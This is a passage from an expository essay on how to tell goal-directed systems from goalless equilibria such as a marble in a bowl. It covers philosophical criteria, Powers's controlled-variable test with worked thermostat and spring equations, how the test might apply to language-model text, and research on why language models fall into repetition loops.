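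Some of Nagel's remarks about pendulums suggest a different reading, on which the forces that push a system away from its state must be independent of the forces that bring it back. Every pendulum discussed so far fails this test, because its deflecting and restoring forces balance. But almost everything with a goal fails it too. A persistent system meets a larger disturbance with a larger correction, so when it is working the two cannot vary independently. The condition also gives a badly wrong result for the heaters, because the one that meets it is the heater on the fixed timetable, whose output doesn't depend on whether the window is open.

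### The governor and the shattered bowl

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield criticised Nagel's earlier position, and Nagel's 1977 reply is the strongest form of his view. Nagel still required independence, but he now allowed for the dependence that the system creates by keeping itself in balance. His example was the steam engine governor associated with James Watt. The engine turns a shaft that carries two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and a linkage reduces the flow of steam, and when it slows down, the arms drop and the flow increases.

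If somebody disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread. No law of nature connects the two. They vary together in a working engine because an engineer joined them. Nagel thinks this distinguishes the engine from a marble, since the law of gravity alone seems to relate a marble's displacement to the force that returns it.

Bedau replies by imagining the bowl shattered. A marble among the pieces can lie anywhere, and no force brings it back to where it was. The balance of forces in the intact bowl therefore depended on the bowl's structure as well as on gravity, so the marble satisfies the revised condition just as the engine does.

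This succeeds against Nagel's wording. Gravity will not return a marble without curved sides, just as steam will not regulate an engine without a linkage. But the two cases still differ. Disconnecting the governor leaves two quantities that can vary independently, the engine's speed and the spread of the arms. An engineer could even reconnect them backwards, so that a faster engine received more steam. Shattering the bowl leaves only the marble's position, because the bowl never had a separate part whose state varied with that position and controlled the force.

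Tugby's *Teleology* comes close to this point by suggesting that Nagel's condition and negative feedback are connected. As Tugby describes it, a feedback mechanism has something like a detector, and it is hard to think of one whose controlling variables depend on each other by the laws of nature. Tugby adds that a ball in a bowl is clearly not a feedback mechanism. That is right if feedback requires a detector, but wrong if a causal loop is enough, because the marble's position determines the force on it, the force changes its velocity, and the velocity changes its position. The marble has no detector, since no part of the bowl can give a false reading of its position in the way a thermometer can when it sticks at 20 degrees while the room cools to 15.

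Requiring a detector may be the most useful idea in Nagel's defence, though the criterion is then no longer purely behavioural. Bedau holds that definitions based on internal structure, such as feedback loops, lead to similar conclusions, but he says so only in a note and gives no worked example.

The last condition Bedau examines comes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, who requires that the causal connection between disturbance and correction be neither simple nor direct. The connection is clearly simple and direct in a marble, but not in a woodpecker's search for grubs. Bedau responds by describing a pendulum that hangs from a balloon, with a steel weight on a rubber band above an electromagnet, all supported by a second pendulum. He then moves it to a gravity-free chamber, powers the magnet from a distant waterfall, and makes the temperature depend on the number of vehicles on the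 Golden Gate Bridge. The connections are now very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

This proves that indirectness is not sufficient. It does little to show that no arrangement of parts could be sufficient, because nothing Bedau adds helps the pendulum overcome anything. He relies on a general argument published elsewhere for that larger conclusion.

Okasha reached a similar verdict thirty years later. In his view, no account based on the organisation of a system has managed to exclude the marble, identify a single goal, and allow for goals that the system never reaches. He recommends looking for an inner state that represents the goal and that the system compares with its actual state. A thermostat's setting is a candidate, and a marble has nothing comparable. A standing objection, which Tugby also discusses, is that a thermostat represents a temperature only metaphorically.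 Okasha is not sure that inner representations will cover everything biologists have called goal-directed. If they do not, he thinks we should conclude that people project goals onto processes that remind them of their own actions.

Another possible repair is to consider what a system would do in circumstances that have not arisen. Scheffler's cat at the mouse-hole would catch a mouse if one came out. In *The property of goal-directedness* (2024), Tugby supposes that just as a mouse appears, the owner offers the cat some salmon. The cat goes for the salmon, so it loses its original goal in the situation that was supposed to reveal it. A disturbance to a text could also remove a goal. The sentence that puts the detective on a ship to Lima might give her a reason to stay there, and if she didn't return, that would be poor evidence of what she wanted before. The marble presents the opposite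 difficulty, because we can confidently predict what it would do after thousands of different pushes, but this doesn't mean it has a goal.

### A return that benefits somebody

Bedau's own solution to the equilibrium problem is that a goalless system returns to its state without benefiting anyone or anything. The woodpecker gains from finding grubs, and the people who run a steam engine gain from its steady speed, but a marble's return need not benefit anyone.

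To support this, Bedau gives two examples in which a marble in a bowl provides a benefit. In one, a creature has an organ built like a marble in a bowl, and it keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. In the other, people use a marble and bowl to measure how stable a surface is. Bedau argues that the marble's behaviour in both cases has a function and contributes to a goal, although the marble rolls exactly as it would without the benefit. He denies that the larger system's complexity makes the difference, because a solar system full of moons, rings and comets could contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither would need to have a goal.

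Bedau uses "value" to mean being good for a thing with interests of its own. Water is good for a plant in this sense, whether or not anybody cares about the plant. The whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a continual supply of water, but the water is not good for it, because a whirlpool cannot be better or worse off. Bedau treats value only as a necessary condition. He adds in a note that a system's behaviour need not actually be valuable, as long as an appropriate person believed or intended it to be.

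The balance organ example adds a controller as well as a benefit, because the organ is useful only if the creature responds when the marble moves, such as by shifting its weight until the marble is back at the bottom. The solar system has neither a controller nor a benefit, so we can't use it to tell which of them matters.

Benefit and control can occur separately. A hollow beside a mountain road catches falling rocks and so protects drivers, but neither the hollow nor the rocks have a goal. Bedau can accept this, since he does not claim that a benefit is sufficient for a goal. Control without a benefit is more awkward for him. Tugby repeats an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener of a weapon that turns out, against its designer's intentions, to be organised to kill innocent people. Suppose it follows them when they run and finds another route when they shut a door. Nobody gains from this,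 and nobody believed or intended that it would be good. It still seems obvious that the weapon is pursuing them. Bedau could call it a faulty instrument of its designer's original purpose, but that describes the weapon's intended use better than its behaviour.

If Bedau is right, measurements of recovery cannot distinguish systems with goals from those without. A marble in syrup has the same successive distances from the bottom of its bowl, 8, 4, 2 and 1, whether the bowl is part of an animal or sits in a cupboard. To find out whether the return serves a goal, an investigator has to ask who benefits from it. When a detective comes back into a story, the readers may benefit. Her return can be good for the character or the network only if they have interests, and the speed and reliability of the return cannot establish whether they do.

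### Attractors with further requirements

Some philosophers accept that a goal is an attractor but deny that every attractor is a goal. Barandiaran and Rama give two reasons in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. First, if a goal were simply the state in which a system ends up, no system could fail to reach its goal, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. Second, goals disappear when an agent achieves them. Someone who has had enough to drink stops looking for water, whereas the bottom of the bowl attracts a marble as much after it arrives as before.

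Barandiaran and Rama treat a goal as a temporary attractor in a landscape that changes as the agent acts. They compare this to a ball on an elastic blanket. The ball rolls toward low ground, but its weight also stretches the blanket and changes where the low ground is. Clamps and stakes can alter the shape further. They locate agency in the shaping of the landscape, which includes holding a low point in place for a time and changing it once the ball gets there, and they warn against identifying the agent with the ball. Their account also allows for goals that the animal will never achieve. A migrating bird, for example, may keep heading for a breeding ground that climate change has ruined.

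They require goal-directed behaviour to have initiation, modulation and meaningful termination. Initiation means that the activity comes to depend on the goal, perhaps gradually. When a person happens to find a 50-euro note in the street, bending down to pick it up is directed at the note, although the walk up to that point was not. Modulation means compensating for disturbances along the way, or changing strategy if an obstacle makes the first one useless. Meaningful termination means that what the agent does afterwards depends on whether it succeeded.

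They illustrate this with a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in one particular glass. The refrigerator and pantry have no ginger ale, so the guest goes to a shop, which lacks the right brand, and then to a café, which has it. The guest then stops looking for ginger ale and starts looking for the glass. If the café hadn't had it either, the guest might have settled for another drink or given up and gone to talk to a friend. Either choice would make sense given the guest's other goals.

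A marble meets only a small part of these requirements. It compensates for a push, but if a barrier blocks its path, it has no other way to reach the bottom. Its arrival leads to nothing further and leaves the bowl's shape unchanged. The climbing toy is no better, and a thermostat also does poorly. The thermostat switches the heating off at 20 °C, which looks like a response to success, but if the furnace has run out of fuel, it leaves the switch on indefinitely and does nothing different.

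Barandiaran and Rama would not mind excluding the thermostat. They think that an agent's goals arise from a network of habits that has to keep itself going, and that when a machine falls short of the goals its designers attributed to it, the failure typically has no consequences for the machine. Excluding the thermostat is a serious drawback for anyone who regards it as a borderline case. But an investigator can use the three requirements as tests, and as a guide to which behaviour to look for, without accepting their theory of where goals come from. A system might meet some of the requirements and not others.

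Repeating an action after it fails is not always evidence of a goal. Somebody who knocks on a door several times is probably still trying to get an answer. Barandiaran and Rama contrast this with a soldier in shock who keeps pulling the trigger of an empty machine gun. They call such repetition "loopy or blind", and hold that it rules out a goal because the results no longer affect what the soldier does. For the first few seconds, records of the knocking and the trigger-pulling might look much alike. To tell them apart, an observer has to see whether the knocking stops when the door opens.

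The termination requirement also means an experiment should continue after the system returns. If the detective returned from Lima because she aims to solve the case, she should start questioning people about it again and be free to leave once she has solved it. If she returned only because the earlier pages mention her so often, solving the case would not necessarily make her less likely to appear on the next page.

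## Constant pushes and blocked senses as stricter tests

A flick, or a window opened for a moment, is over before the recovery begins, so the system only has to undo its effect. A constant push is harder to withstand because, to stay near its resting state, the system has to oppose the push with an equal force, or an equal supply of heat, for as long as it lasts. Some systems that recover equally well from a knock behave differently under a constant push.

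### Resting off centre

The marble in syrup covers a fraction a of its remaining distance to the bottom at each step. Suppose a slow current in the syrup also carries it outward by d centimetres at each step. Then

x(t+1) = (1 − a)·x(t) + d

The marble comes to rest at x = d/a, where a step leaves x unchanged. If a = 0.5 and d = 1, a marble that starts at the bottom is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 centimetres out after the first four steps, and it settles at 2. There, the slope moves it back 1 centimetre per step and the current carries it out by the same amount.

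A heater that makes up half of the present temperature gap at each step does no better. If somebody leaves a window open and the room loses 1 degree per step, the gap follows the same equation and the room stays 2 degrees too cold. The heater cannot close the gap because it produces heat only when there is a gap. *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960) states the general point that a control system under a lasting disturbance settles with an error just large enough to maintain the output that opposes the disturbance.

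Flies seem to show the same shortfall. A fly inside a turning striped drum turns with the drum, but always slightly more slowly. A textbook by Camhi explains that if the fly kept up perfectly, the stripes would stop slipping across its eyes and nothing would make it turn. The neuroscientist Henry Yin disputes this account in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (2013). He argues that the slip is the fly's input, not its error, which arises in the brain when the fly compares the slip with a permitted slip of zero. This is a more plausible place for the comparison, but if the turning is proportional to the error, the fly still needs some slip to keep turning. So an offset under a steady push is poor evidence against a goal, since a marble and a simple controller both show one.

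### Adding up past errors

A controller can remove the offset if it responds to past error as well as present error. Engineers call this integral control. The controller keeps a running total, I, which grows while the room is too cold and shrinks while it is too warm, and it supplies extra heat in proportion to that total:

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5·x(t) − I(t) + d

I(t+1) = I(t) + 0.1·x(t)

As before, x is the gap in degrees. The total changes whenever x is not zero, so the system can rest only at x = 0. The first equation then becomes 0 = −I + d, which gives I = d. At rest, the running total alone supplies the heat lost through the window, so no gap is needed. The table shows both heaters from when somebody leaves the window ajar, with d = 1.

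| Step | Gap, present error only | Gap, with past error | Running total (I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.65 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 1.37 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 2.00 | −0.03 | 1.01 |

The marble in the current has the same figures as the heater that responds only to present error. The accumulating heater also has these figures for the first two steps, so a short experiment would not distinguish it from the other two.

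The accumulating heater also behaves differently when the push ends. If somebody shuts the window after the room has settled, the heater keeps supplying the extra degree until its total runs down. The room becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.65 degrees too warm before it recovers. The marble in syrup creeps back to the bottom without overshooting when the current stops.

If the running total leaks, some of the offset returns. With a leak of 1 per cent per step, the room settles about 0.1 degrees too cold, which an ordinary thermometer might not show. An experimenter who measures no offset can therefore conclude only that any offset is small.

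### A spring whose velocity returns to zero

A full return under a steady push excludes the marble in syrup, but it does not exclude every goalless system. Consider a weight that slides along a track with friction, attached to the wall by a spring. Somebody begins to pull the weight with a constant force d. Let v be the weight's velocity and S the force with which the spring pulls back. In suitable units,

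v(t+1) = v(t) − 0.5·v(t) − S(t) + d

S(t+1) = S(t) + 0.1·v(t)

These are the accumulating heater's equations with different letters. The weight's position adds up its velocity over time, and the spring's pull grows with the change in position, so the pull acts as the running total. With d = 1, the velocity rises through 1 and 1.5 to 1.65, then falls slightly below zero and returns exactly to zero. The weight is then 10 units from where it began, and the spring's pull balances the force. If the force stops, the velocity goes to −1, −1.5 and −1.65, as the heated room overshot when the window closed. A marble in an ordinary bowl without syrup does much the same in a steady breeze, because the slope acts as a spring.

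Because the equations for the heater and the spring are identical, no pattern of pushes could make their records differ. Velocity is a poor choice of variable, since everything that comes to rest has a velocity of zero, and the weight's position has not recovered. That is a good reason to choose the variable before the experiment, but someone who sees only a column of numbers cannot tell whether they are temperatures or velocities. Unlike the spring, the heater has a thermometer, which an experimenter can tamper with.

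### Powers's test

Powers developed a procedure that includes blocking a system's senses, which he and his followers call the Test for the Controlled Variable. A controlled variable is a quantity that a system keeps near some value by opposing whatever would change it. *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial* (Powers, 1995) gives the steps. The investigator picks a variable and a disturbance, and works out from physics or logic how far the disturbance should move the variable. If the actual effect is at least ten times smaller, something must be opposing the disturbance. The investigator must then trace that opposition to an action of the system. Finally, the investigator stops the system from sensing the variable, for instance by asking a person to close their eyes, and repeats the disturbance. If the opposition fails, the system was controlling the variable. If it continues, the investigator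 has picked the wrong variable.

Experiments of this kind with people often use a disturbance that never stops. *Doing Research on Purpose* (Marken, 2014) describes one in which a person moves a mouse to keep a cursor on a target while a computer pushes the cursor with a smoothly varying random disturbance. The person sees only the cursor. For one typical participant, the cursor's average deviation from the target was about 1 per cent of the range it could have moved, and the mouse movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance.

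Marken then fitted two models to the participant's movements. A model in which the cursor's position causes the hand to move accounted for at most 12 per cent of the variation, while one in which the hand also affects the cursor accounted for 99 per cent. In another task, with no continuing disturbance, participants only had to move the cursor up or down according to its colour, and both kinds of model accounted for 91 per cent. The continuing disturbance made it possible to tell a feedback loop from a one-way reaction, but Marken's comparison did not include goalless loops such as a spring.

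Loop gain measures how strongly a loop opposes a disturbance. It is the change that comes back round the loop when the variable changes by one unit, and it is negative when that change opposes the original one. In the experiments reported in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978), a typical minimum was −30. A loop with that gain leaves 1/31 of a disturbance's effect, or about 3 per cent.

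The equations of a control loop show why blocked senses matter. *Perceptual Control Theory* (2022) gives four, which are easier to follow with a gain of 30 and the other constants set to 1. Here Q is the controlled variable, p is what the system senses, r is the setting (Powers's "reference"), e is the error and D is the disturbance:

p = Q

e = r − p

output = 30·e

Q = output + D

Together they give Q = (30r + D)/31, so a disturbance of 31 moves Q by only 1. If the investigator holds p fixed, which replaces the first equation, the error and the output also stay fixed, and the same disturbance moves Q by the full 31.

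### The thermostat, the marble and a stiff spring

A good thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C. An investigator calculates that leaving a window ajar should cool the room by 10 degrees if the furnace keeps burning at its present rate. The room cools by only half a degree, and the gas meter shows that the furnace is burning more. The investigator then closes the window and puts the thermostat's thermometer in a small box that holds it at 20 °C. When the window is opened again, the furnace keeps burning at the same rate and the room cools by the full 10 degrees. Together, the two results show that the thermostat was controlling the temperature.

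For the marble in the current, the result of the first step depends on what the investigator counts as part of the system. If the calculation includes the slope of the bowl, the marble should settle 2 centimetres out, and it does, so the test ends there. If the marble and bowl together are the system, the calculation leaves out the slope, and the current should carry the marble away. Instead, the marble stops at 2 centimetres because the bowl opposes the current. But this system has no sense to block. Covering the bowl or turning off the lights makes no difference, so by Powers's rule the system is not controlling the marble's position. Flattening the bowl would end the opposition, but it would do so by removing what pushes back. To block a sense, an investigator has to supply a false reading and leave the system's power to act intact.

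Without this last step, springs would pass the test. Suppose a steady force moves a weight on a weak spring by 31 centimetres. With a second spring attached, 30 times as stiff, the same force moves the weight by 1 centimetre. If the second spring is the system under test, its loop gain is −30, as high as the figure for Powers's human subjects. The actual effect is well under a tenth of the predicted one, and the second spring is what opposes the force. But it fails the last step, because no one can make it pull as if the weight were somewhere else.

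The same difficulty arises with a human arm. In a demonstration in *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989), one person holds out an arm and another gives it a sharp push downward. The arm rebounds as if on a spring, and an observer can't tell from the movement alone whether this is just elasticity. Electrical recordings from the muscles show that the nervous system is also actively correcting the arm's position.

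### Objections and replies

Yin offers three other reasons for denying that a pendulum controls its position. A pendulum's corrective energy comes from the disturbance, its loop gain is very low, and its restoring force depends only on its displacement, whereas a control system's response also depends on an internal setting. The stiff spring is a counterexample to the claim about gain. The vibrating toy in the antenna dish, which settled under its own battery power, shows that having an independent energy source isn't enough for control. The setting is a better criterion, because turning a thermostat from 20 to 18 degrees changes its response to the same open window. But an observer can't see the setting directly, and while it stays constant, the outdoor temperature predicts a thermostat's output about as well as displacement predicts a pendulum's pull.

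*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, repeats a story from Powers about a later president of the American Society for Cybernetics, who thought that purposeful behaviour could be explained the way gravity explains a drop of water sliding down a slope. The chapter replies that this ignores the closed loop of action and feedback in purposeful systems. That reply works for a drop on a plain slope, whose position has no effect on the force that moves it. It doesn't work for a marble in a bowl, because the marble's position affects the force on it and that force changes its position. Blocking the senses gives a stronger answer, because the marble has no detector to block.

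The last step, blocking a sense, can require knowledge of how the system works inside. Powers says that the test contains no guesses about the internal organisation of the organism, which is true of the earlier steps. Blindfolding a person takes little knowledge of anatomy, but with an unfamiliar machine, an investigator must find out which part does the sensing before blocking it. Someone who cut the wire to the furnace by mistake would also see the opposition to disturbances stop, and might wrongly report that they had blocked the thermostat's sensor.

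Identifying which variable is being controlled is a separate problem. The same chapter gives the example of testing why a Mr Smith is walking down the street. If he is out for exercise, he should refuse a lift. If he wants a newspaper and hears that the corner shop has run out, he should turn toward a vending machine in the other direction. But the chapter also mentions that he might be breaking in new shoes, in which case he would refuse a lift too. Powers and colleagues recommended trying every kind of disturbance the investigator can think of. A computer demonstration, *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, applies a separate disturbance to each of three figures on a screen while a person moves one of them on purpose. It identifies that figure from the correlations between each figure's movements and its own disturbance. This works well with three candidates, but nobody can list every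 possible reason for Mr Smith's walk.

In Yin's experiment, six hungry rats pressed a lever for food. Yin's team raised the average number of presses needed per pellet from 5 to 20. At their old rate of pressing, the rats would have received a quarter as much food. Instead they pressed faster, and the supply stayed fairly constant. Yin concludes that they were controlling the rate at which food arrived. Giving the rats free pellets as well would be a good check. Powers's 1978 analysis predicts that they would press less, and stop when the free supply reached the rate they had been maintaining. Powers reports that this prediction agrees with earlier observations.

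Behaviour after a block can be ambiguous. A greylag goose rolling an egg into her nest with her bill completes the movement even if the egg is taken away. Lorenz and Tinbergen, who described this in 1938, called it a fixed action pattern, which runs to its end once started. Marken thinks the goose is trying to restore the pressure of the egg against her bill. People in his tracking task likewise keep moving the mouse for a while after the computer secretly disconnects it. Continued movement fits both accounts. A more informative test would be to nudge the egg sideways during the roll and see whether the bill follows it. For the same reason, the test after a block is whether the system's actions still match the disturbances, not whether it stops acting.

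Powers equated goals with settings of this kind, so for him a system that passes the test has a goal. Powers (1993) acknowledged that his theory was still a minority position after 40 years. One can accept the test without the theory and use it to find out whether a system measures a variable and acts on the measurement.

### Pushing at every token and hiding the result

Injecting a sentence into a story is a single disturbance, whereas a steady push requires interference at every token. The software could add a fixed amount to the raw scores of certain words each time it picks the next word. Researchers have also used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the network's internal activations while it writes.

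Suppose an experimenter tries to push the detective's story toward Lima by adding 2 points to the score of every word connected with that city. At temperature 1, words that together had a 1 per cent chance of coming next now have about a 7 per cent chance. The experimenter can calculate this direct effect at each token from the network's scores. The effect over several pages is much harder to calculate, because each Lima word that appears changes the probabilities of what follows. The experimenter would have to predict it from a comparison, such as applying the same push to stories that give nobody a reason to stay out of Lima.

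The choice of variable matters as much here as it did for the spring. Under a steady push, the story might move to Lima by the third page and stay there. A researcher who measured how much each page differed from the one before would see the difference rise and then return fully to its earlier level, even though the story was still in Lima. It would also be wrong to require the story to stay the same, since stories are supposed to move. Powers allows for this with the example of a police car that stays ten feet behind another car while both slow down. For the detective, a suitable variable might be how much of each page concerns her case, wherever she is.

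To block the network's sensing, the software would have to keep two versions of the text. Readers would see the version changed by the push, while the network would read one with the words it would have written without the push. Lima words should then appear at the rate that the direct effect predicts. If they are rarer when the network can read its own disturbed text, reading the text leads it to oppose the push, and if they are more common, reading amplifies the push.

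The test is simpler when only one sentence is injected. The experimenter hides the sentence that sends the detective to Lima, and the network continues the story without it. She will probably still be in the harbour town on the next page, because she never left in the text the network reads. So the experimenter looks instead for lines that bring her back, such as the bribe to the ship's mate. If those lines appear only when the network can read about the ship, they are responses to the disturbance.

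Even this result would be weaker evidence of a goal in a language model than in a thermostat. A marble senses nothing, but a language model reads its context to write any word, including the next word of a repetition loop. Hiding the repeated text would therefore stop the loop without showing that the loop had a goal. An experimenter would also need to find something that determines the target, as a thermostat's setting does. The twenty pages before the injection could play this role. If the experimenter rewrote them around the harbour master and the story then returned to him, those pages would be determining where the story returns. However, a story that merely continued its usual pattern would also return to him.

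## How a repetition loop keeps itself going

A repetition loop is the clearest case of a text that continues its own pattern. The model writes the same phrase or sentence again and again, sometimes until the software stops it at a length limit. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows a model continuing an encyclopedia entry about a crater on the Moon. The model gave the crater's age in one ordinary sentence, then wrote, "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands," and repeated that sentence for the rest of the text.

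In the Wikipedia articles on which Xu and colleagues trained their model, only about 0.02 per cent of sentences repeat the one before. The model therefore had hardly any loops to imitate, so something other than imitation must explain why it produced one. It was using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

### One copy makes the next likelier

Suppose a text contains the sentence "I love oranges" and the model has begun another sentence with "I love". The first sentence makes "oranges" more likely to come next. If the model writes "oranges", the context then contains two copies of the sentence, and a third becomes even more likely. This rise in a sentence's probability with each repetition is called self-reinforcement.

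Xu and colleagues made the founding measurement with a model of 750 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources: Wikipedia, a collection of books, and strings of tokens drawn at random. They repeated each sentence up to 100 times, fed the result to the model, and recorded the probability it gave to every token. For the nth repetition of a sentence with L tokens, the average token probability is

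TPₙ = (1/L) × the sum of P(token | everything before it) over the L tokens

A second measure, IPₙ, is the share of tokens that have a higher probability than they had when the sentence first appeared. The third, the winner rate, is the share of tokens that have gained probability and are also the model's most probable token at that position. When every token in a sentence meets both conditions, greedy decoding is certain to copy the whole sentence.

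After a single repetition, more than 90 per cent of token probabilities had risen in all three sources. All three measures kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. They rose faster and levelled off higher for sentences that were more likely at the start. Greedy decoding is therefore especially prone to loops, because it produces likely sentences.

In this experiment, the model had not written any of the repeated text. The rise came from the copies in the context, so it cannot depend on the model having chosen a sentence it preferred.

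Larger models show a stronger effect. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, repeated the sentence "Answer is A" to the seven-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B. The probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. In two families of models, with up to 65 billion parameters, ten repetitions greatly raised the probability of the repeated sentence. Even strings of random tokens reached probabilities near 1, whereas Xu and colleagues had found a weaker effect for such strings. Yan and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because their models were larger and trained on much more text.

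They also tested how little of a sentence has to repeat. In one experiment they kept two tokens fixed and filled the other positions with new random tokens at each repetition, so the only regularity was that the first fixed token came before the second. When the two were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens stood between them, it rose to about 0.2, and the distance made little difference.

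Yan and colleagues counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. A network trained to predict such text does better if it learns this pattern. The pattern is harmless as long as a person is writing the text, but during generation the model predicts from its own output. If it repeats a sentence by chance, the repetition is then evidence that the sentence recurs in this text.

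Xu and colleagues also reversed the effect. They fine-tuned their model on artificially repeated sentences, using a penalty to train it to lower a sentence's probability at each repetition. The model then repeated itself much less and predicted ordinary text no worse than before. This is better evidence than the rising curves alone that self-reinforcement is a cause of loops and not just a symptom.

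### How the copying works

Most language models are transformers, networks that contain many small components called attention heads. At each position in the text, a head gives weight to certain earlier positions and brings information forward from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how two kinds of head together can continue the sequence A B C A B with C. The first kind, a previous-token head, records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C carries "came after B". At the latest B, the second kind, an induction head, finds the position that carries "came after B" and raises the score of the token there, which is C.

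In a small two-layer model, these two kinds of head are enough to produce the copying. Larger models are more complicated. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier work showing that certain individual neurons also help cause repetition. Loops that look alike can also differ inside the model. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared repetition that arose in ordinary prose with repetition that followed a prompt made of repeated examples, and found different patterns of probability and attention in the two cases.

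In the crater sentence, when the circuit reaches "South", it finds the token that followed "South" earlier, "Crater", and copies it. It then copies "is" after "Crater", and so on to the full stop, where the sentence starts again. Each repetition adds another place to copy from, so after twenty copies there are twenty places that all have the same next token. The circuit doesn't need to represent the whole sentence or track how many copies are still to come.

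Attention also shifts as a loop goes on. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that the models they studied attended mostly to the very beginning of the text and to the latest tokens, in a V-shaped pattern. Once copies fill the recent text, they receive most of the attention that goes to it. This makes the model more confident in the next copy, which then fills more of the recent text.

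*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the repeated copies sustain a loop by removing them. This is a more direct test than a picture of attention during a loop, which does not prove that they do. When a model writes, its software stores a numerical record of every past token to avoid recomputing it. LoopGuard detects a loop and deletes the records of the repeated stretch. It keeps the opening of the text, a thin sample of the distant past, and some recent tokens from outside the repetition. On long prompts designed to cause loops, this cut the share of runs that looped by more than 90 percentage points. The procedure also discards other parts of the context, so the result does not fully isolate the effect of the copies, but it supports the view that a loop depends on the model's access to them.

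### Loops in newer models

Repetition loops still occur in models newer than those in which researchers first measured them. Duan and colleagues wrote 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division to many decimal places and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The open reasoning models they tested, which write out long working before they answer, looped in 15 to 62 per cent of responses. Two closed models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looped on about 5 per cent of the problems when they reasoned first. Neither looped on questions from a mathematics competition. The rate evidently depends heavily on the task, so a model that rarely loops in ordinary use may still loop on other problems.

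The loops of digits appeared in every type of model and still occurred at temperature 1, while the loops of whole statements occurred mostly in reasoning models. When either kind of loop began, the model's uncertainty about the next token fell abruptly to almost zero. In the statement loops that the team examined closely, the network's internal activations also became nearly identical from one cycle to the next.

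*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes the same behavior in models with 26 and 31 billion parameters. After several hundred tokens of reasoning, the models sometimes repeated a single word or short phrase until they reached the length limit. They also produced a looser kind of loop, in which a numbered list continued but several entries had the same content.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended the measurement of self-reinforcement to 200 copies and to eleven newer models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They report log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of continuing the loop and the probability of leaving it. The log-odds rose steeply over the first few copies and were between 6 and 18 after 200 copies, depending on the model. At 6, the chance of leaving the loop at a typical token is about 1 in 400, and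 at 18 it is about 1 in 66 million.

### The chance of leaving

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, works out how the chance of leaving a loop depends on temperature. At each step the token that continues the loop has the highest raw score, or logit, and every other token is a possible exit. The logit gap is the difference between the top score and the score of a competitor. At temperature T, a competitor is e^(−gap/T) times as likely as the loop's own token. If there is only one competitor, the probability of staying in the loop at that step is

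P(stay) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T))

A cycle is one pass through the repeated phrase. At low temperatures, the model nearly always leaves where the gap is smallest, and the chance of leaving during a cycle is approximately

P(leave in one cycle) ≈ m × e^(−gap/T)

Here the gap is the smallest in the cycle, and m is the number of exits with that gap. Physicists use a formula of the same form for a particle that random jolts eventually knock out of a well. The gap corresponds to the depth of the well, and the temperature to the strength of the jolts.

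For a loop with a gap of 3 and a single exit, the chance of leaving in any one cycle at T = 0.5 is about e⁻⁶, or 0.0025, so the probability that the loop lasts 100 cycles is 0.78. Doubling the temperature to T = 1 raises the chance of leaving to 0.047 per cycle, by the exact formula, and lowers the probability of lasting 100 cycles to 0.008. The approximate formula, which becomes less accurate as the temperature rises, puts this last probability at 0.006.

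The law follows almost directly from how sampling turns scores into probabilities, so an experiment was unlikely to contradict it. Farid still had to measure how large real gaps are and how they change. He used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and Pythia-160M, one of a series of models built for research. Each continued 40 short openings by greedy decoding for 320 tokens. With each model, 37 of the 40 continuations ended in a loop, typically repeating a phrase of 22 or 23 tokens. Farid also estimated the gaps from how the chance of leaving the loop changed with temperature, and these estimates were typically within about 7 per cent of the measured gaps.

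The gaps grew as the loops went on. The table shows the median gap for GPT-2 at three points, and the chance of leaving the loop that each gap would imply if there were only one exit.

| Cycle of the loop | Smallest gap (median) | Chance of leaving per cycle, T = 0.5 | Chance of leaving per cycle, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 6th | 2.33 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 20th | 3.63 | 0.0007 | 0.03 |

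At the lower temperature, a young loop would break about one time in three, and a loop in its twentieth cycle about one time in 1,400. Pythia-160M behaved similarly, with a median gap of 0.47 in the second cycle and 2.77 by the tenth. Real loops are easier to leave than the table suggests, because many other tokens score only slightly below the nearest competitor. Farid found that a calculation using only the nearest competitor overestimated by more than a third the temperature at which a loop has an even chance of surviving.

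In most of the loops, the gap eventually levelled off. A curve that levels off gave the best fit for 21 of 36 loops in GPT-2 and 26 of 37 in Pythia-160M, with typical final gaps of 4.2 and 3.6. Once the gap has levelled off, the loop has the same small chance of ending in each cycle, so it eventually ends. If the gap instead kept growing by a fixed amount each cycle, the chance of leaving would shrink so fast that some loops would never end, at any temperature. The newer models that Chen and Wang tested mostly still showed a slow rise at 200 copies, so the levelling may be less complete in those models.

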